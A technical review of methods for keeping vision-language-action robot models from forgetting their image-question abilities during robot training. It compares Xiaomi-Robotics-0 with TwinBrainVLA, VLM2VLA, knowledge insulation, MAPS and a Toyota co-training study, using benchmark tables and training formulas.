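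Copying is a plausible explanation, but it doesn't fully account for the loops. Six actions last a fifth of a second, so copying a prefix could prolong a fling but wouldn't obviously start another. Cai and colleagues don't report how often the loops occurred. A more direct test would be to give the head the same prefix with different images and measure how much its actions change. The results so far suggest that the remedies help as a group, but don't show which of them matters.

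### Sorting Lego

The Lego tests used structures of 5, 10 and 20 bricks, with three designs per size. Each model attempted every design three times, then made three attempts at a mixed set of 34 bricks, some single and some in groups of two or three. Each model was therefore tested on 417 bricks in total. A brick counted as a success if it ended up in the right bin for its colour.

All four models had similar success rates, though the two that waited did slightly better. Cai and colleagues explain that the models that kept moving reacted less to what was happening and grasped less precisely, so tension between a brick and the gripper's fingers could shoot the brick out of the workspace. The complete model, which kept moving, still sorted the most bricks per minute, ahead of the version with plain training RTC.

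Both tasks test speed and dexterity more than broad understanding. Xiaomi trained a separate version of its model for each task, using hundreds of hours of recordings. To sort Lego, the robot must tell colours apart, but it can learn from the recordings which bricks go in which bin without knowing the word "red". π0.5 averaged only 10.6 on Xiaomi's image questions, yet after adaptation it folded towels about as fast as the version of Xiaomi's model that waited. To test whether a robot still understands instructions, Xiaomi would have to change them, for instance by asking it to put the red bricks in the blue bin.

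## Do other teams find that mixing works, and what else has been tried?

Mixing image-text data into robot training worked for Xiaomi but failed for another team that used the same backbone. *TwinBrainVLA*, which came out in January 2026, a month before Xiaomi's model, reports that scores on image questions fell steeply even when half of the training samples were image-text data. Other teams have looked for ways to protect a VLM's abilities, either instead of mixing or alongside it.

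### The same backbone, a different result

*TwinBrainVLA* trained Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct and an older Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. With robot data alone, the newer model's POPE score dropped from 88.87 to 0.04. The paper also tried an equal mix of robot data and general questions about images, but scores on POPE, SEED, ScienceQA and MME, four benchmarks Xiaomi also used, still fell as training went on.

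The paper plots the scores for mixed training without giving numbers. It describes the decline as steep for both kinds of training but says that mixing "merely mitigates the symptoms", so the mixture probably helped a little. Xiaomi's mixture did far better, with a POPE score of 88.5 after training. The two teams' POPE scores for the original model are less than one point apart, so differences in testing are unlikely to explain the gap after training.

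The two mixtures differed in many ways at once. The last four table entries for the equal mixture come from the team's main experiments, because the paper doesn't give these settings for the mixing test.

| | Equal mixture | Xiaomi's mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Image-text share of samples | One half | One seventh |
| Image-text data | General questions and answers, source not named | More than 80 million captions, questions, object locations and plans |
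| Robot data | Two public datasets, Bridge-V2 and Fractal | About 200 million timesteps from several datasets |
| How the backbone learns to act | From the corrections of a new flow-matching head | From Choice Policies |
| Samples per update | 256 | 32,768 |
| Updates | 40,000 | At most 40,000 in step one |

Xiaomi's model forgot less even though Xiaomi used a smaller share of image-text data, so the ratio alone can't explain the difference, but the absolute amount of image-text data might. With the settings in the table, the equal mixture would have included about 5 million image-text samples, while Xiaomi drew between 94 and 187 million if step one took at least half of its updates. However, Xiaomi also trained on at least a hundred times as many robot samples, which should have caused more forgetting.

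Longer training could still help if the old ability gets worse and then recovers, as in the two-weight illustration. A team that stopped at the low point would conclude that mixing doesn't work. Xiaomi's larger batches may also have helped, because each update used thousands of image-text samples instead of 128.

Another possible cause is the balance between the two losses, which can't be checked because neither team reports their relative weights. The content of the image-text data could also matter. Xiaomi's machine-written labels were probably close to the backbone's own style, while questions from other sources may have pulled the backbone towards a different style.

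The action head is another possible cause, because early corrections from a new head could have damaged the backbone in ways that the image-text samples didn't repair. In Xiaomi's first step, the only new parts were the small ones that turn action tokens into movements.

These explanations are hypotheses, because neither team tested the differences one at a time. A useful first test would be to repeat the equal mixture with Xiaomi's image-text data and change nothing else. If the scores did not drop, the data would be the main reason.

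The team also had little reason to search for a better mixture, because its main argument for a rival design is that mixing fails, whereas Xiaomi did have reason to search for one. Results from other teams vary too. Zhou and colleagues preserved some question-answering ability by mixing but lost much of the robot's skill, while a study from the Toyota Research Institute found that mixing restored question-answering ability. Mixing can fail on this backbone, as the equal mixture did, so the details of Xiaomi's recipe matter more than the general idea of mixing.

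### A frozen copy beside a trainable one

*TwinBrainVLA* instead uses two copies of the same VLM, one frozen and one trained only on robot data. Both copies process the camera images and the instruction, but only the trainable one passes information to the action head.

At each layer, the trainable copy can look up information from both copies. Its keys and values are

K = [sg(K_frozen); K_trainable]

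V = [sg(V_frozen); V_trainable]

The semicolon joins the two lists into one, and sg means "stop-gradient". The model uses the numbers inside the brackets of sg as usual, but training passes no corrections back through them. If robot training has blurred the difference between the red and the blue brick in the trainable copy, a query from that copy can still find the difference in the frozen one.

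The frozen copy uses no information from the trainable one, so it answers questions about images exactly as the original VLM does. This design rules out forgetting, but tests are needed to show whether the robot benefits from access to the old knowledge.

On SimplerEnv, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a spoon on a towel, the paired model succeeded 64.5% of the time. A model with a single trainable copy of the same backbone succeeded 55.2% of the time. To check whether the gain came from the second copy's billions of extra parameters, the team also trained both copies, which gave 58.8%. In these tests, adding the second copy raised the success rate by 3.6 points, and keeping it frozen raised it by another 5.7.

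The second difference could be due to chance, because its 95% margin of error is about 6 points if each average comes from 480 trials in total. But freezing raised success from 49.0% to 58.4% with the older Qwen model, so the benefit is probably real.

The team also used 300 demonstrations to teach a real robot to put red, green and blue blocks in a box, then asked for a yellow block. The paired model succeeded in 15 of 30 attempts and the single-copy model in 9. When told to put all the blocks in the box, the paired model succeeded in 3 of 30 attempts and the single-copy model in none. Both differences favor the paired model, but they are small for so few attempts.

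The main drawback is that the robot's computer has to run two large VLMs. The backbone accounts for most of Xiaomi-Robotics-0's parameters, so a second copy would almost double the model's size. The team tried to avoid needing two copies by training a single-copy model to imitate the internal activity of the paired model's trainable copy. It succeeded 58.4% of the time, which closes about a third of the gap between the single-copy model and the paired one. But without the frozen copy, the model is no longer guaranteed to keep its ability to answer questions.

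### Movements in ordinary words

Hancock and colleagues' model, VLM2VLA, writes each movement as ordinary text, such as "move forward by 4.2 centimeters". They use neither the second copy nor the image-text data. They chose text because they think robot data causes forgetting by looking so unlike what a VLM normally produces.

Google's Gemini 2.5 created the training data by dividing the recordings in the Bridge-V2 dataset into short steps and describing them in words. For the red brick, the first description might be "move to the red brick", then a rough plan such as "move down and slightly forward", and then the distances to move as a list of numbers. The VLM learns to write all three in this order.

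Training changes the VLM only through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. If W is one of the original weight matrices, the adapted model uses

W′ = W + BA

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers. With B at 1,000 by 8 and A at 8 by 1,000, training adjusts only 16,000 numbers. The product BA has the same shape as W, but it can change the layer's output in only eight independent directions. This limits how much training can overwrite. It doesn't rule out forgetting, since a change in a few directions can still do damage if those directions matter for old tasks.

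Hancock and colleagues started from Gemma-3-12B-IT and tested it on twelve sets of image questions before and after robot training. On every set, the trained model kept at least 85% of the original score. The average, excluding MME, which they score on a different scale, fell from 63.9 to 59.6, or 93% of the original. Xiaomi's model kept the same share on its own ten tests.

To see how much the wording mattered, they trained a second version that replaced each digit in the movements with one of the VLM's ten least likely tokens. This version kept 91% of the original average. They conclude that LoRA is mainly responsible for preventing the forgetting.

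Six of the tests were also among Xiaomi's. The table gives each model's score as a percentage of its own original VLM's score.

| Test | Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | VLM2VLA, movements in words | VLM2VLA, digits as rare tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI2D | 96% | 94% | 94% |
| ChartQA | 77% | 106% | 76% |
| MMBench | 95% | 89% | 92% |
| MME | 94% | 118% | 92% |
| MMMU | 89% | 93% | 100% |
| TextVQA | 92% | 94% | 93% |

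The wording made a large difference on only two of these tests, ChartQA and MME. One guess is that practice writing digits helps on ChartQA, where the answers are often numbers. A model that writes distances in ordinary digits gets this practice constantly. The version with rare tokens learned to express numbers in another way, and Xiaomi's backbone doesn't write its movements as text at all. Both lost about a quarter of their original ChartQA score. The guess doesn't obviously explain the MME result, since MME questions take a yes or no. Xiaomi could test it easily by adding samples in which the model writes out distances.

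Describing actions in ordinary words also helped the robot. In one task, it had to pick up the object above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a *Pokémon* character absent from the robot data. VLM2VLA succeeded in 60% of 30 attempts, while the version with rare tokens succeeded in 30%. The two scored similarly on image questions, so the gap in the robot task supports the view that a model can keep an ability without using it to act.

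The tradeoff is that VLM2VLA is slow and its movements are limited, so a robot using it could not fold a towel. It takes a median of 6.1 seconds to generate one set of movements, about 76 times as long as Xiaomi-Robotics-0 needs for a chunk, though the hardware may differ. It can move the gripper in straight lines but can't rotate it, and it relies on Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether each step is finished.

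### Is the mixing ratio too costly to tune?

Hancock and colleagues object that the ratio of image-text data to robot data is hard to choose. Finding one that works for both answering questions about images and controlling a robot may take many training runs, each followed by tests on a real robot. Few teams can run a thorough search with models of several billion parameters.

*Xiaomi-Robotics-0* reports only one mixing ratio, but that ratio preserved most of the original scores. A reasonable guess at the ratio may therefore work if the image-text data is large and varied enough. The extra computation is also moderate, because at this ratio a team adds one image-text sample for every six robot samples it would have used anyway.

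The reply has two weaknesses. Xiaomi doesn't say how many ratios it tried before settling on this one, so it may have searched for a good ratio without reporting it. And mixing in equal parts failed on the same backbone, so at least some settings need care, even if the ratio isn't the critical one. Xiaomi also had to produce more than 80 million labelled samples, which a smaller team might find harder than tuning a ratio.

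The objection also applies to the alternatives. With LoRA, a team has to choose the width of the added matrices, which determines how much the model can learn and forget.

Hancock and colleagues also argue that mixing doesn't guarantee success, because π0.5 trained on image-text data and still scored low. This is weak evidence, since the public release of π0.5 may be incomplete. Their MolmoAct results are another reason for caution, because the model scored 2.0 on AI2D in their test and 72.0 in Xiaomi's. A score of 2.0 is far below what guessing would earn, so it probably reflects answers in the wrong format. Comparing a model with the one it was trained from, in the same laboratory, is much safer than comparing models across laboratories.

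### Blocking the action head's corrections

Driess and colleagues combine mixing with a stop-gradient between the action head and the backbone, a method they call knowledge insulation. The head can use the backbone's keys and values, but its corrections don't reach the backbone.

A new head can do harm because which way the backbone changes depends on the head's random starting weights. Suppose the backbone produces a number k = 2, the head multiplies it by a weight h, and the correct output is 3. The loss is (hk − 3)², and its slope with respect to k is 2(hk − 3)h. If h starts at 0.5, the slope is −2 and gradient descent raises k, but if h starts at −0.5, the slope is +4 and gradient descent lowers k. A stop-gradient sets the slope for k to zero, so only h changes.

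Physical Intelligence, the company where Driess and colleagues developed the method, hypothesizes that the head's corrections damage language by disrupting the close attention a VLM pays to words before robot training. The model would then pick up other correlations first, such as which object the robot usually grasps in a given scene.

With the corrections blocked, the backbone needs another way to learn about movement. Driess and colleagues convert actions into tokens and train the backbone on them by next-token prediction, along with ordinary image-text data. They make the tokens with a method called FAST, which describes each joint's movement over a chunk as a sum of slow and fast waves, rounds the size of each wave, and compresses the resulting numbers. A smooth movement consists mostly of slow waves, so it needs few tokens.

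The total loss is

L = L_tokens + αL_flow

L_tokens is the loss on both the text and the action tokens, L_flow is the flow-matching loss, and α sets the balance between them. Because of the stop-gradient, L_flow changes only the head. At run time, the robot uses the head and skips the action tokens, because generating them would be far too slow. The earlier model π0-FAST, which acts by producing such tokens, takes about 750 milliseconds to generate one second of movement on an RTX 4090, while Xiaomi-Robotics-0 takes 80 milliseconds on the same card.

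In a test with a drawer, a model trained without the barrier followed the instruction about 5% to 10% of the time, compared with about 75% for the full method. It also needed 7.5 times as many training steps to clear a table equally well. The full method also includes action tokens and image-text data, so the barrier may account for only part of the improvement.

Xiaomi's two training steps use much the same idea as the method from Driess and colleagues. In both methods, the backbone learns about movement from its own objective, and training the new flow-matching head doesn't change the backbone. Xiaomi trains the backbone and the head one after the other, while Driess and colleagues train them at the same time.

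Other teams have adopted the method. The review *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026) reports that Physical Intelligence used it in a later model, π0.6, which still follows language after training. Kadam and Parsa treat the method as a refinement that developers can combine with several kinds of action output.

### Does the barrier help?

Three experiments from 2026 gave conflicting results on whether blocking corrections helps. In *Wiring Matters*, it did. The experiment added a head that predicts affordances, meaning which parts of a scene the robot can act on. The model succeeded on about 93% of the simulated LIBERO tasks without this head, 85.5% when the head's corrections reached the backbone, and 96.2% when a stop-gradient blocked them.

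The damage was greatest when the robot had to use the instruction to choose between possibilities. Tasks with one distinctive object stayed at 100%. This fits Physical Intelligence's hypothesis, although a head that predicts affordances may produce different corrections from one that predicts movements.

*VLAFlow* (2026) found the opposite with a model that learns to describe its actions in language. On one set of tasks, blocking corrections only reduced success from 97.2% to 96.3%. On another, it reduced success from 72.3% to 45.8%. The paper suggests that corrections from the action loss may teach the backbone how actions relate to their outcomes.

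*Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026) has the most useful experiment on forgetting, because it measured how well the model answered image questions as well as how well it controlled a robot. The team trained four versions of the model, each starting from a VLM with no robot training, and tested them on five tasks. The versions were scored on task progress, which gives partial credit for unfinished attempts.

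| Training | Average task progress |
|---|---|
| All losses together, corrections reach the backbone | 57.0% |
| Corrections blocked at first, then allowed | 49.6% |
| Flow matching only | 36.6% |
| Corrections blocked throughout | 31.9% |

All four versions scored similarly on image questions. The version with blocked corrections scored slightly higher, so blocking them preserved a little more understanding, but it made the robot perform much worse. That version's head also learned more slowly and ended with a higher loss, probably because the backbone's output didn't suit the head and corrections from the head couldn't change it.

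Xiaomi may still have been right to freeze its backbone in step two, because the backbone had already learned to predict movements in step one. In this experiment, the backbone was still learning while the head was using it. Xiaomi would need to compare its recipe with joint training to find out which produces the better robot.

Allowing or blocking the head's corrections barely changed the question scores, so those corrections are also less likely to have caused the collapse with the equal mixture on Xiaomi's backbone. The data or the balance of the losses becomes a more likely cause, although the two teams used different training data.

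Wall-OSS-0.5 also reports some of the newest scores from before and after robot training. Its score for locating things in robot scenes rose by 21.8 points, while its score on RealWorldQA, a test with questions about everyday scenes, fell by 15.0. So a model that trains on image-text data can improve at tasks close to robot work and still lose much of its general ability. Xiaomi's results show a milder version of this pattern, with no measurable change on ERQA and large losses on charts and school science.

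### Limits on how far the weights move

Huang and colleagues try to reduce forgetting with MAPS, a method that pulls the model's weights back towards their original values during training. The pull is strong in some parts of the model and weak or absent in others.

They first froze different parts of small VLAs to see which ones needed to change. These models have two image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which convert pictures into numbers for the language layers. DINOv2 is good at shape and depth, and SigLIP is good at matching images with words. With nothing frozen, one model succeeded on 8.9% of simulated tasks with unfamiliar objects or surroundings. Freezing DINOv2 raised this to 33.6%, while freezing the language layers lowered it to 1.2%.

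Freezing wasn't reliable, however. Fixing the early language layers ruined performance on these tasks but improved it on LIBERO. Huang and colleagues therefore replaced it with a softer limit, whose strength is

λₖ = λ_max(1 − (k − 1)/(n − 1))

where n is the number of parts and k is a part's position in the model. The limit is strongest for DINOv2, the first part, and falls in equal steps to zero for the last language layers.

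After each update, the program checks whether the latest slope of the loss favours moving back towards the original weights. If it does, and the weights have moved further away anyway because of momentum from earlier updates, the program applies

θ = θ̃ − λₖr(θ̃ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the original value, θ̃ is the value after the update, and r is the share of the total distance from θ₀ that the update added. Suppose a weight started at 1.00, was 1.20 before the update and is 1.25 after it. Its distance from the start has grown from 0.20 to 0.25, so r is 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. With a strength of 1, the program moves the weight back by 0.05 to 1.20, which cancels the update. With a strength of 0.5, the weight ends at 1.225, and with a strength of zero it stays at 1.25.

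On a real robot arm trained with 600 demonstrations of four tasks, MAPS raised the success rate from 40.0% to 72.5%. When Huang and colleagues changed the objects, for example from a Coke can to a Red Bull can, it raised the rate from 22.5% to 52.5%. Each rate comes from 40 attempts. The benefit varied a lot in simulation, where one model gained 26.9 points on unfamiliar SimplerEnv tasks and another gained only 1.5.

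MAPS needs no extra data and adds no parameters to the finished model, so it takes the fewest resources of these methods to run. But it too has a setting to tune, because the best maximum strength ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 across models and tests. The training program also has to store the original weights to measure how far the current ones have moved.

MAPS may not preserve a model's ability to answer questions, because it protects the image encoders most and leaves the last language layers, which produce the text, free to change. The model could still recognise a red brick but lose the ability to write "red". The gains on unfamiliar objects show that the robot generalises better, but they are only indirect evidence of whether the VLM can still answer questions. A team could use image-text data alongside MAPS to protect the layers that MAPS leaves free.

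### What Xiaomi did next

Xiaomi kept mixing in the same image-text data for the successor, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, but trained the backbone and the action head together and mentions no barrier between them. This setup resembles the version that performed best in the Wall-OSS-0.5 experiment.

Image-text data made up a smaller share of the successor's training than of Xiaomi-Robotics-0's. Xiaomi doesn't report the successor's scores on image questions, so its report doesn't show whether this smaller share was enough to prevent forgetting. Comparing the two models on the ten earlier tests could help show how much image-text data a VLA needs.

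Xiaomi focused on the amount of robot data instead. In one experiment, it varied the amount of training data recorded with hand-held grippers from none to about 20,000 hours, then adapted each model to robots and tested it in unfamiliar surroundings. The success rate rose from 26% to 75%.

Xiaomi-Robotics-1, the successor, also did better on RoboDojo, a set of simulated tasks. In the category for open-ended instructions, it scored 3.94, the highest of ten models, while Xiaomi-Robotics-0 scored 0.22, the lowest. Both models trained on the same image-text collection, so the improvement probably came from the robot data or the new training method.

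## Does keeping these abilities make the robot act better?

Mixing image-text data into robot training probably does help a robot with unfamiliar tasks and instructions, but the best evidence comes from the Toyota Research Institute, not Xiaomi. Xiaomi tested a version of its model trained without image-text data only on questions about images, where it scored zero. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* gives no success rate for that version on any real or simulated robot task, so its results don't show how much the mixing contributed to the full model's success at controlling robots.

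### Xiaomi's results in simulation

Xiaomi adapted the model to three sets of simulated tasks, and on each it beat every model Xiaomi compared it with. It succeeded in 98.7% of attempts on LIBERO, which has 40 single-arm tasks in four groups that vary the layout, the objects, the goal and the length of the task. In CALVIN, the robot gets five instructions in a row. The model completed an average of 4.80 when its training data included the test environment and 4.75 when it didn't.

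For SimplerEnv, Xiaomi trained the model on recordings of real robots and tested it in simulated versions of their surroundings. With a Google robot, the model succeeded 85.5% of the time when the simulation closely matched the real scene and 74.7% when the appearance varied at random. With a WidowX arm, it succeeded 79.2% of the time.

These tests are a poor measure of whether image understanding helps a robot, because models with almost none of it left can also do well. In Xiaomi's comparison, π0 had a success rate of 94.2% on LIBERO but averaged only 0.2 on image questions. π0.5 had a success rate of 96.9% and averaged 10.6, though its public release may not show everything it can express in text. After enough practice on 40 tasks, a robot can often infer the right movement from the scene, with little need for a VLM's wider knowledge.

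### An outside test with changed scenes and instructions

In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested the released model on LIBERO and two harder variants. LIBERO-Plus changes the scene, for example by moving the camera, while LIBERO-Para rewords the instructions. They ran each test three times without further training on the changes. The table compares Xiaomi's model with π0.5, UnifoLM-VLA-0 from the Chinese robot maker Unitree, and GR00T-N1.7 from Nvidia.

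| Success rate (%) | Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | π0.5 | UnifoLM-VLA-0 | GR00T-N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LIBERO | 98.10 | 96.52 | 97.92 | 97.88 |
| Camera moved | 40.22 | 70.63 | 57.03 | 64.40 |
| Robot changed | 55.63 | 75.12 | 68.37 | 38.40 |
| Objects rearranged | 75.87 | 86.47 | 79.19 | 74.94 |
| Visual noise added | 86.78 | 87.05 | 79.26 | 84.36 |
| Background changed | 90.43 | 95.82 | 95.14 | 93.72 |
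| Lighting changed | 94.51 | 96.76 | 93.70 | 94.87 |
| Average of the six changes | 73.91 | 85.31 | 78.78 | 75.12 |
| Instructions reworded | 75.73 | 71.33 | 82.24 | 74.26 |

Of these four models, Xiaomi's had the highest success rate on the standard tasks but the lowest average success rate when the scene changed. Moving the camera lowered its success rate the most. Good image understanding may do little to prevent this kind of failure.

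Suppose a camera looks straight down at a table, and 10 pixels in its image correspond to 1 centimetre. The gripper starts directly below the camera. A red brick appears 100 pixels left of the image's centre, so the gripper has to move 10 centimetres left. If someone slides the camera 5 centimetres left, the brick appears only 50 pixels left of the centre, but the gripper still has to move 10 centimetres. A model that still treats the image's centre as the gripper's position stops 5 centimetres short. "On the left" would be the right answer to where the brick is in both images.

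Rewording instructions tests more directly what a robot model has retained from its VLM. LIBERO-Para contains 4,092 reworded instructions. According to *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), 870 change only the words for the action, 259 change only the words for the object, and 2,963 change both.

*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) gives similar examples for a LIBERO task in which the robot must pick up a black bowl and place it on a plate. One rewording replaces the verbs with "retrieve" and "settle". Another describes where the bowl is and adds that "its new spot is on the plate". A person would do the same thing in each case.

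Rewording the instructions lowered the success rate of Xiaomi's model by about 22 points. The model still did better than π0.5 and slightly better than GR00T-N1.7, though the gap to GR00T-N1.7 is about as large as GR00T-N1.7's variation between runs. UnifoLM-VLA-0 did best. Xiaomi's lead over π0.5 is only 4.4 points, even though the two models' averages on Xiaomi's image questions differ by 60. The lead would probably be larger if answering such questions were closely tied to following reworded instructions.

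The ranking also depends on how the instructions are reworded. LIBERO-Plus has its own language test, which Wang and colleagues left out of the average for scene changes. Xiaomi's model succeeded 89.02% of the time on that test. π0.5 did better than GR00T-N1.7 on it, but did worse on LIBERO-Para.

### What "pending verification" means

Wang and colleagues label their results for Xiaomi's model "pending verification" because the run has not yet passed their checklist, which covers the logs, the exact code version, the origin of the weights, and whether the test followed the official rules. The label doesn't mean that they found an error. Their 98.10% on standard LIBERO is close to Xiaomi's own 98.7%, which makes a serious mistake in the basic setup less likely.

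They allow strict comparisons only between "protocol-faithful" results, which include those for π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7. They class UnifoLM-VLA-0 as a "near-reproduction" because its test setup differed from the official one in ways they disclose. By their standard, the rankings of Xiaomi's model and UnifoLM-VLA-0 are provisional.

Even full verification wouldn't show what mixing contributes, because the four models differ in backbone, robot data, action head and size, which ranges from 3.4 billion parameters for GR00T-N1.7 to 8.9 billion for UnifoLM-VLA-0. π0.5's training also included image-text data, so it can't serve as a no-mixing baseline for Xiaomi's model. Isolating the effect of mixing requires training the same model with and without the image-text data.

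### The Toyota experiments

In *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, Lin, Arora and colleagues (2026) made this comparison at the Toyota Research Institute by training 89 VLAs and testing them in 58,000 simulated and 2,835 real attempts. Their main models started from PaliGemma 2, a Google VLM with three billion parameters, and had a small flow-matching head. The basic robot data was 523 hours of a two-armed robot doing 403 tasks, partly in simulation.

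They then added other kinds of data to this, first one at a time and then in combination. The additions were questions about images (mostly about where things are and how they relate in space), written descriptions of the robot recordings and of videos of people, and recordings of other robots. They also tried turning movements into tokens. The questions and descriptions totaled 50 million image-text samples.

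They tried three training schedules for each kind of data.

| Schedule | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Single phase | Robot data and added data | None |
| Added data first | Added data | Robot data |
| Added data throughout | Added data | Robot data and added data |

Xiaomi-Robotics-0 used one image-text sample for every nine robot samples and multiplied the text loss by 0.02, choosing both values by experiment. The robot did worse on familiar tasks when the image-text share or the loss weight was higher, and it lost the benefit on unfamiliar tasks when either was too low. This partly supports Hancock and colleagues' objection that the ratio needs tuning. It also suggests that a mixture chosen only to preserve the robot's ability to answer image questions could make it worse at familiar tasks.

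Adding image questions had no statistically significant effect on tasks from the training data. It helped when lighting, colours or camera settings changed, when the simulated task was new, and when a real robot had to follow instructions about particular objects. The single-phase schedule also produced a benefit, which more training can't explain because a phase normally had 200,000 updates of 128 samples with or without the added data. That benefit required only about 2.6 million image-text samples, counting repeats, far fewer than Xiaomi used.

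The comparison between the two longer schedules is the most relevant to forgetting. Both models trained on the same image questions in the first phase, but only one kept training on them while it learned to control the robot. That model did better on new tasks and at following instructions, especially when the instructions involved objects absent from the robot data. Lin and colleagues suggest that continued training on the questions prevented catastrophic forgetting. But the model may also have learned something new from the additional questions, so the improvement may not come entirely from preventing forgetting.

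If their explanation is right, Xiaomi may lose some of the benefit when it drops the image-text data in post-training. The Toyota results don't show how much, because Xiaomi's post-training starts from a model that has already learned to act.

### How large was the benefit?

Training for the final Toyota model combined image questions, both kinds of written descriptions, and recordings of other robots. The model succeeded 72.6% of the time on eight simulated tasks that required new skills with familiar objects and surroundings. In one task, the robot had to put the red food in a container, and in another it had to tell fruit from vegetables.

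When following instructions on the real robot, the model completed 69.4% of the task on average, with partial credit for reaching the right object, grasping it, carrying it to the right place and putting it down correctly. The instructions covered familiar objects, unfamiliar objects, and familiar objects described in new ways, such as "writing tools" for pens. Each model made 45 attempts in each setting.

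Lin and colleagues report gains over the robot-only model of 36.4% on new tasks and 45.3% on instructions, but they don't say whether these are percentage points or relative increases. The table shows what the robot-only model's results would be under each reading.

| | Final model | Robot-only model, if gains are relative | Robot-only model, if gains are in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| New simulated tasks | 72.6% | 53.2% | 36.2% |
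| Following real instructions | 69.4% | 47.8% | 24.1% |

Even on the more conservative reading, the gains are about 19 and 22 points, which is too large to attribute to chance. The final model also trained on 1,150 hours of recordings of other robots, however, so image-text data was not the only source of the gains.

The same model was a good starting point for learning harder tasks. After training on 200 demonstrations of each of three long tasks, such as packing a string bag, it completed 90.2% of the steps on average. The robot-only model did worse after the same training, mostly because its movements were imprecise. For example, it often failed to line up a cap with a bottle. Recognizing bottles better would do little to fix that, so the added data seems to have improved more than object recognition.

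Turning movements into tokens produced no significant benefit, and FAST tokens made the robot worse at new tasks. Driess and colleagues use FAST tokens to train the backbone in their method. Lin and colleagues think the tokens might help with much more robot data than their study had.

### Acting better without answering questions

The Toyota team also tested the VLMs inside its robot models on questions about images. The table shows the VLMs' percentage scores on four tests. Xiaomi also used two of these, MMBench and SEED. The other two, RealWorldQA and GQA, contain questions about everyday scenes and the relations between objects.

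| Model | MMBench | SEED | RealWorldQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original PaliGemma 2 | 1 | 24 | 24 | 32 |
| Robot data only | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| With image questions | 26 | 49 | 39 | 58 |
| With recordings of other robots | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Final model | 56 | 63 | 47 | 58 |
| PaliGemma 2 tuned to follow instructions | 68 | 70 | 55 | 60 |

Training on robot data alone destroyed the model's ability to answer questions, as it did in Xiaomi's experiment. When image questions were added to the training data, the model scored far higher than the VLM it came from. That VLM, a version of PaliGemma 2 without much training in following instructions, scored 1% on MMBench, probably because its answers were in the wrong form. So the mixture both preserved what the model knew and taught it to answer questions.

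Adding image questions to the training didn't improve every score. On the perception part of MME, the model trained with them scored 88, compared with 194 for the robot-only model and 702 for the original. The final model scored 1,320.

Lin and colleagues point out that the robot-only model was weak at image questions and in unfamiliar situations, while the final model did well at both. But adding recordings of other robots improved performance on new tasks and instruction following, even though the resulting VLM could answer almost no image questions. So a robot can improve in unfamiliar situations without regaining the ability to answer in text. The model may still have kept or gained useful knowledge that it couldn't express.

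### Reasoning before moving

A model that can still write could, in principle, use that ability to work out what to do before it moves. For the red brick, it might first write that the left gripper should move forward and down towards the brick, then produce the movement. Lin and colleagues tested this with simple script-generated descriptions of movements, richer descriptions written by GPT-5, and tokens representing the motion in videos.

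They tried three ways of using this written reasoning. One model always reasoned before acting, during both training and use. A second reasoned in half of its training examples and whenever it controlled the robot. A third was trained the same way but controlled the robot without reasoning. None of them did better than models that learned to produce the same descriptions as a separate training task. Reasoning based on GPT-5's descriptions or the video tokens sometimes made the robot perform worse.

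Errors in the reasoning are one likely cause. If the model writes that the brick is on the right when it is on the left, its movement will probably be wrong too. The simulated tasks also had clear goals and needed little planning, and the written steps described movements instead of longer plans. Reasoning in writing might still help with a task such as deciding in which order to take apart a Lego structure.

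### Do better VLMs make better robots?

If the robot needed a VLM's general abilities, VLMs with higher scores should usually make better robot models. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VLM4VLA* by turning nine VLMs into robot models the same way. They added a single token to each VLM's input and a small network that converts the result for that token into an action chunk. These additions made up less than 1% of the parameters. They then trained all of each model's weights on the robot data. Each model received one camera image and the instruction, but no information about the robot's joints.

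The table shows six of the nine. The CALVIN tests used an environment that wasn't in the training data, the SimplerEnv tests used the WidowX arm, and the LIBERO column covers only the ten long tasks.

| VLM | CALVIN, tasks completed out of five | SimplerEnv | LIBERO, long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 4.14 | 49.0% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 3.94 | 56.3% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4.04 | 58.3% | 46.2% |
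| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 4.08 | 44.8% | 46.8% |
| PaliGemma 2 | 3.41 | 57.3% | 46.2% |
| Kosmos-2 | 3.10 | 60.4% | 55.0% |

Kosmos-2, an older VLM and the smallest of the nine, did worst on CALVIN and best on SimplerEnv. Within the Qwen3-VL family, the smallest model did best on both CALVIN and LIBERO.

Zhang and colleagues measured the relation between general ability and robot control with the correlation coefficient r. It is 1 when two scores rise together along a straight line, −1 when one falls along a straight line as the other rises, and 0 when there is no linear relation. The value was 0.839 for CALVIN, −0.358 for SimplerEnv and −0.194 for LIBERO. The square of r is the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for, which is 70%, 13% and 4% respectively. With only nine models, a correlation weaker than about 0.67 in either direction could easily be chance, so the negative values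 are not evidence that better VLMs make worse robots.

The measurements are also rough. Each model made only 96 attempts on SimplerEnv, so the 95% margin for the difference between two models is about 14 points, nearly as large as the gap between the best and worst models. Kosmos-2 and the PaliGemma models lacked scores on many of the tests used for the Qwen models, so Zhang and colleagues estimated their general ability from fewer tests and adjusted the estimates downwards. General scores may therefore predict control somewhat better than these correlations suggest, but not well enough to use them for choosing a backbone.

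Starting from a VLM made a much larger difference than which VLM was used. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B from random weights instead of its pretrained ones, its score fell from 3.86 to 1.38 completed tasks on CALVIN and from 48% to 16% on SimplerEnv. The knowledge in a VLM is evidently a useful starting point for learning to act, but this doesn't show that the model must still be able to answer questions after robot training.

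### The part that processes images

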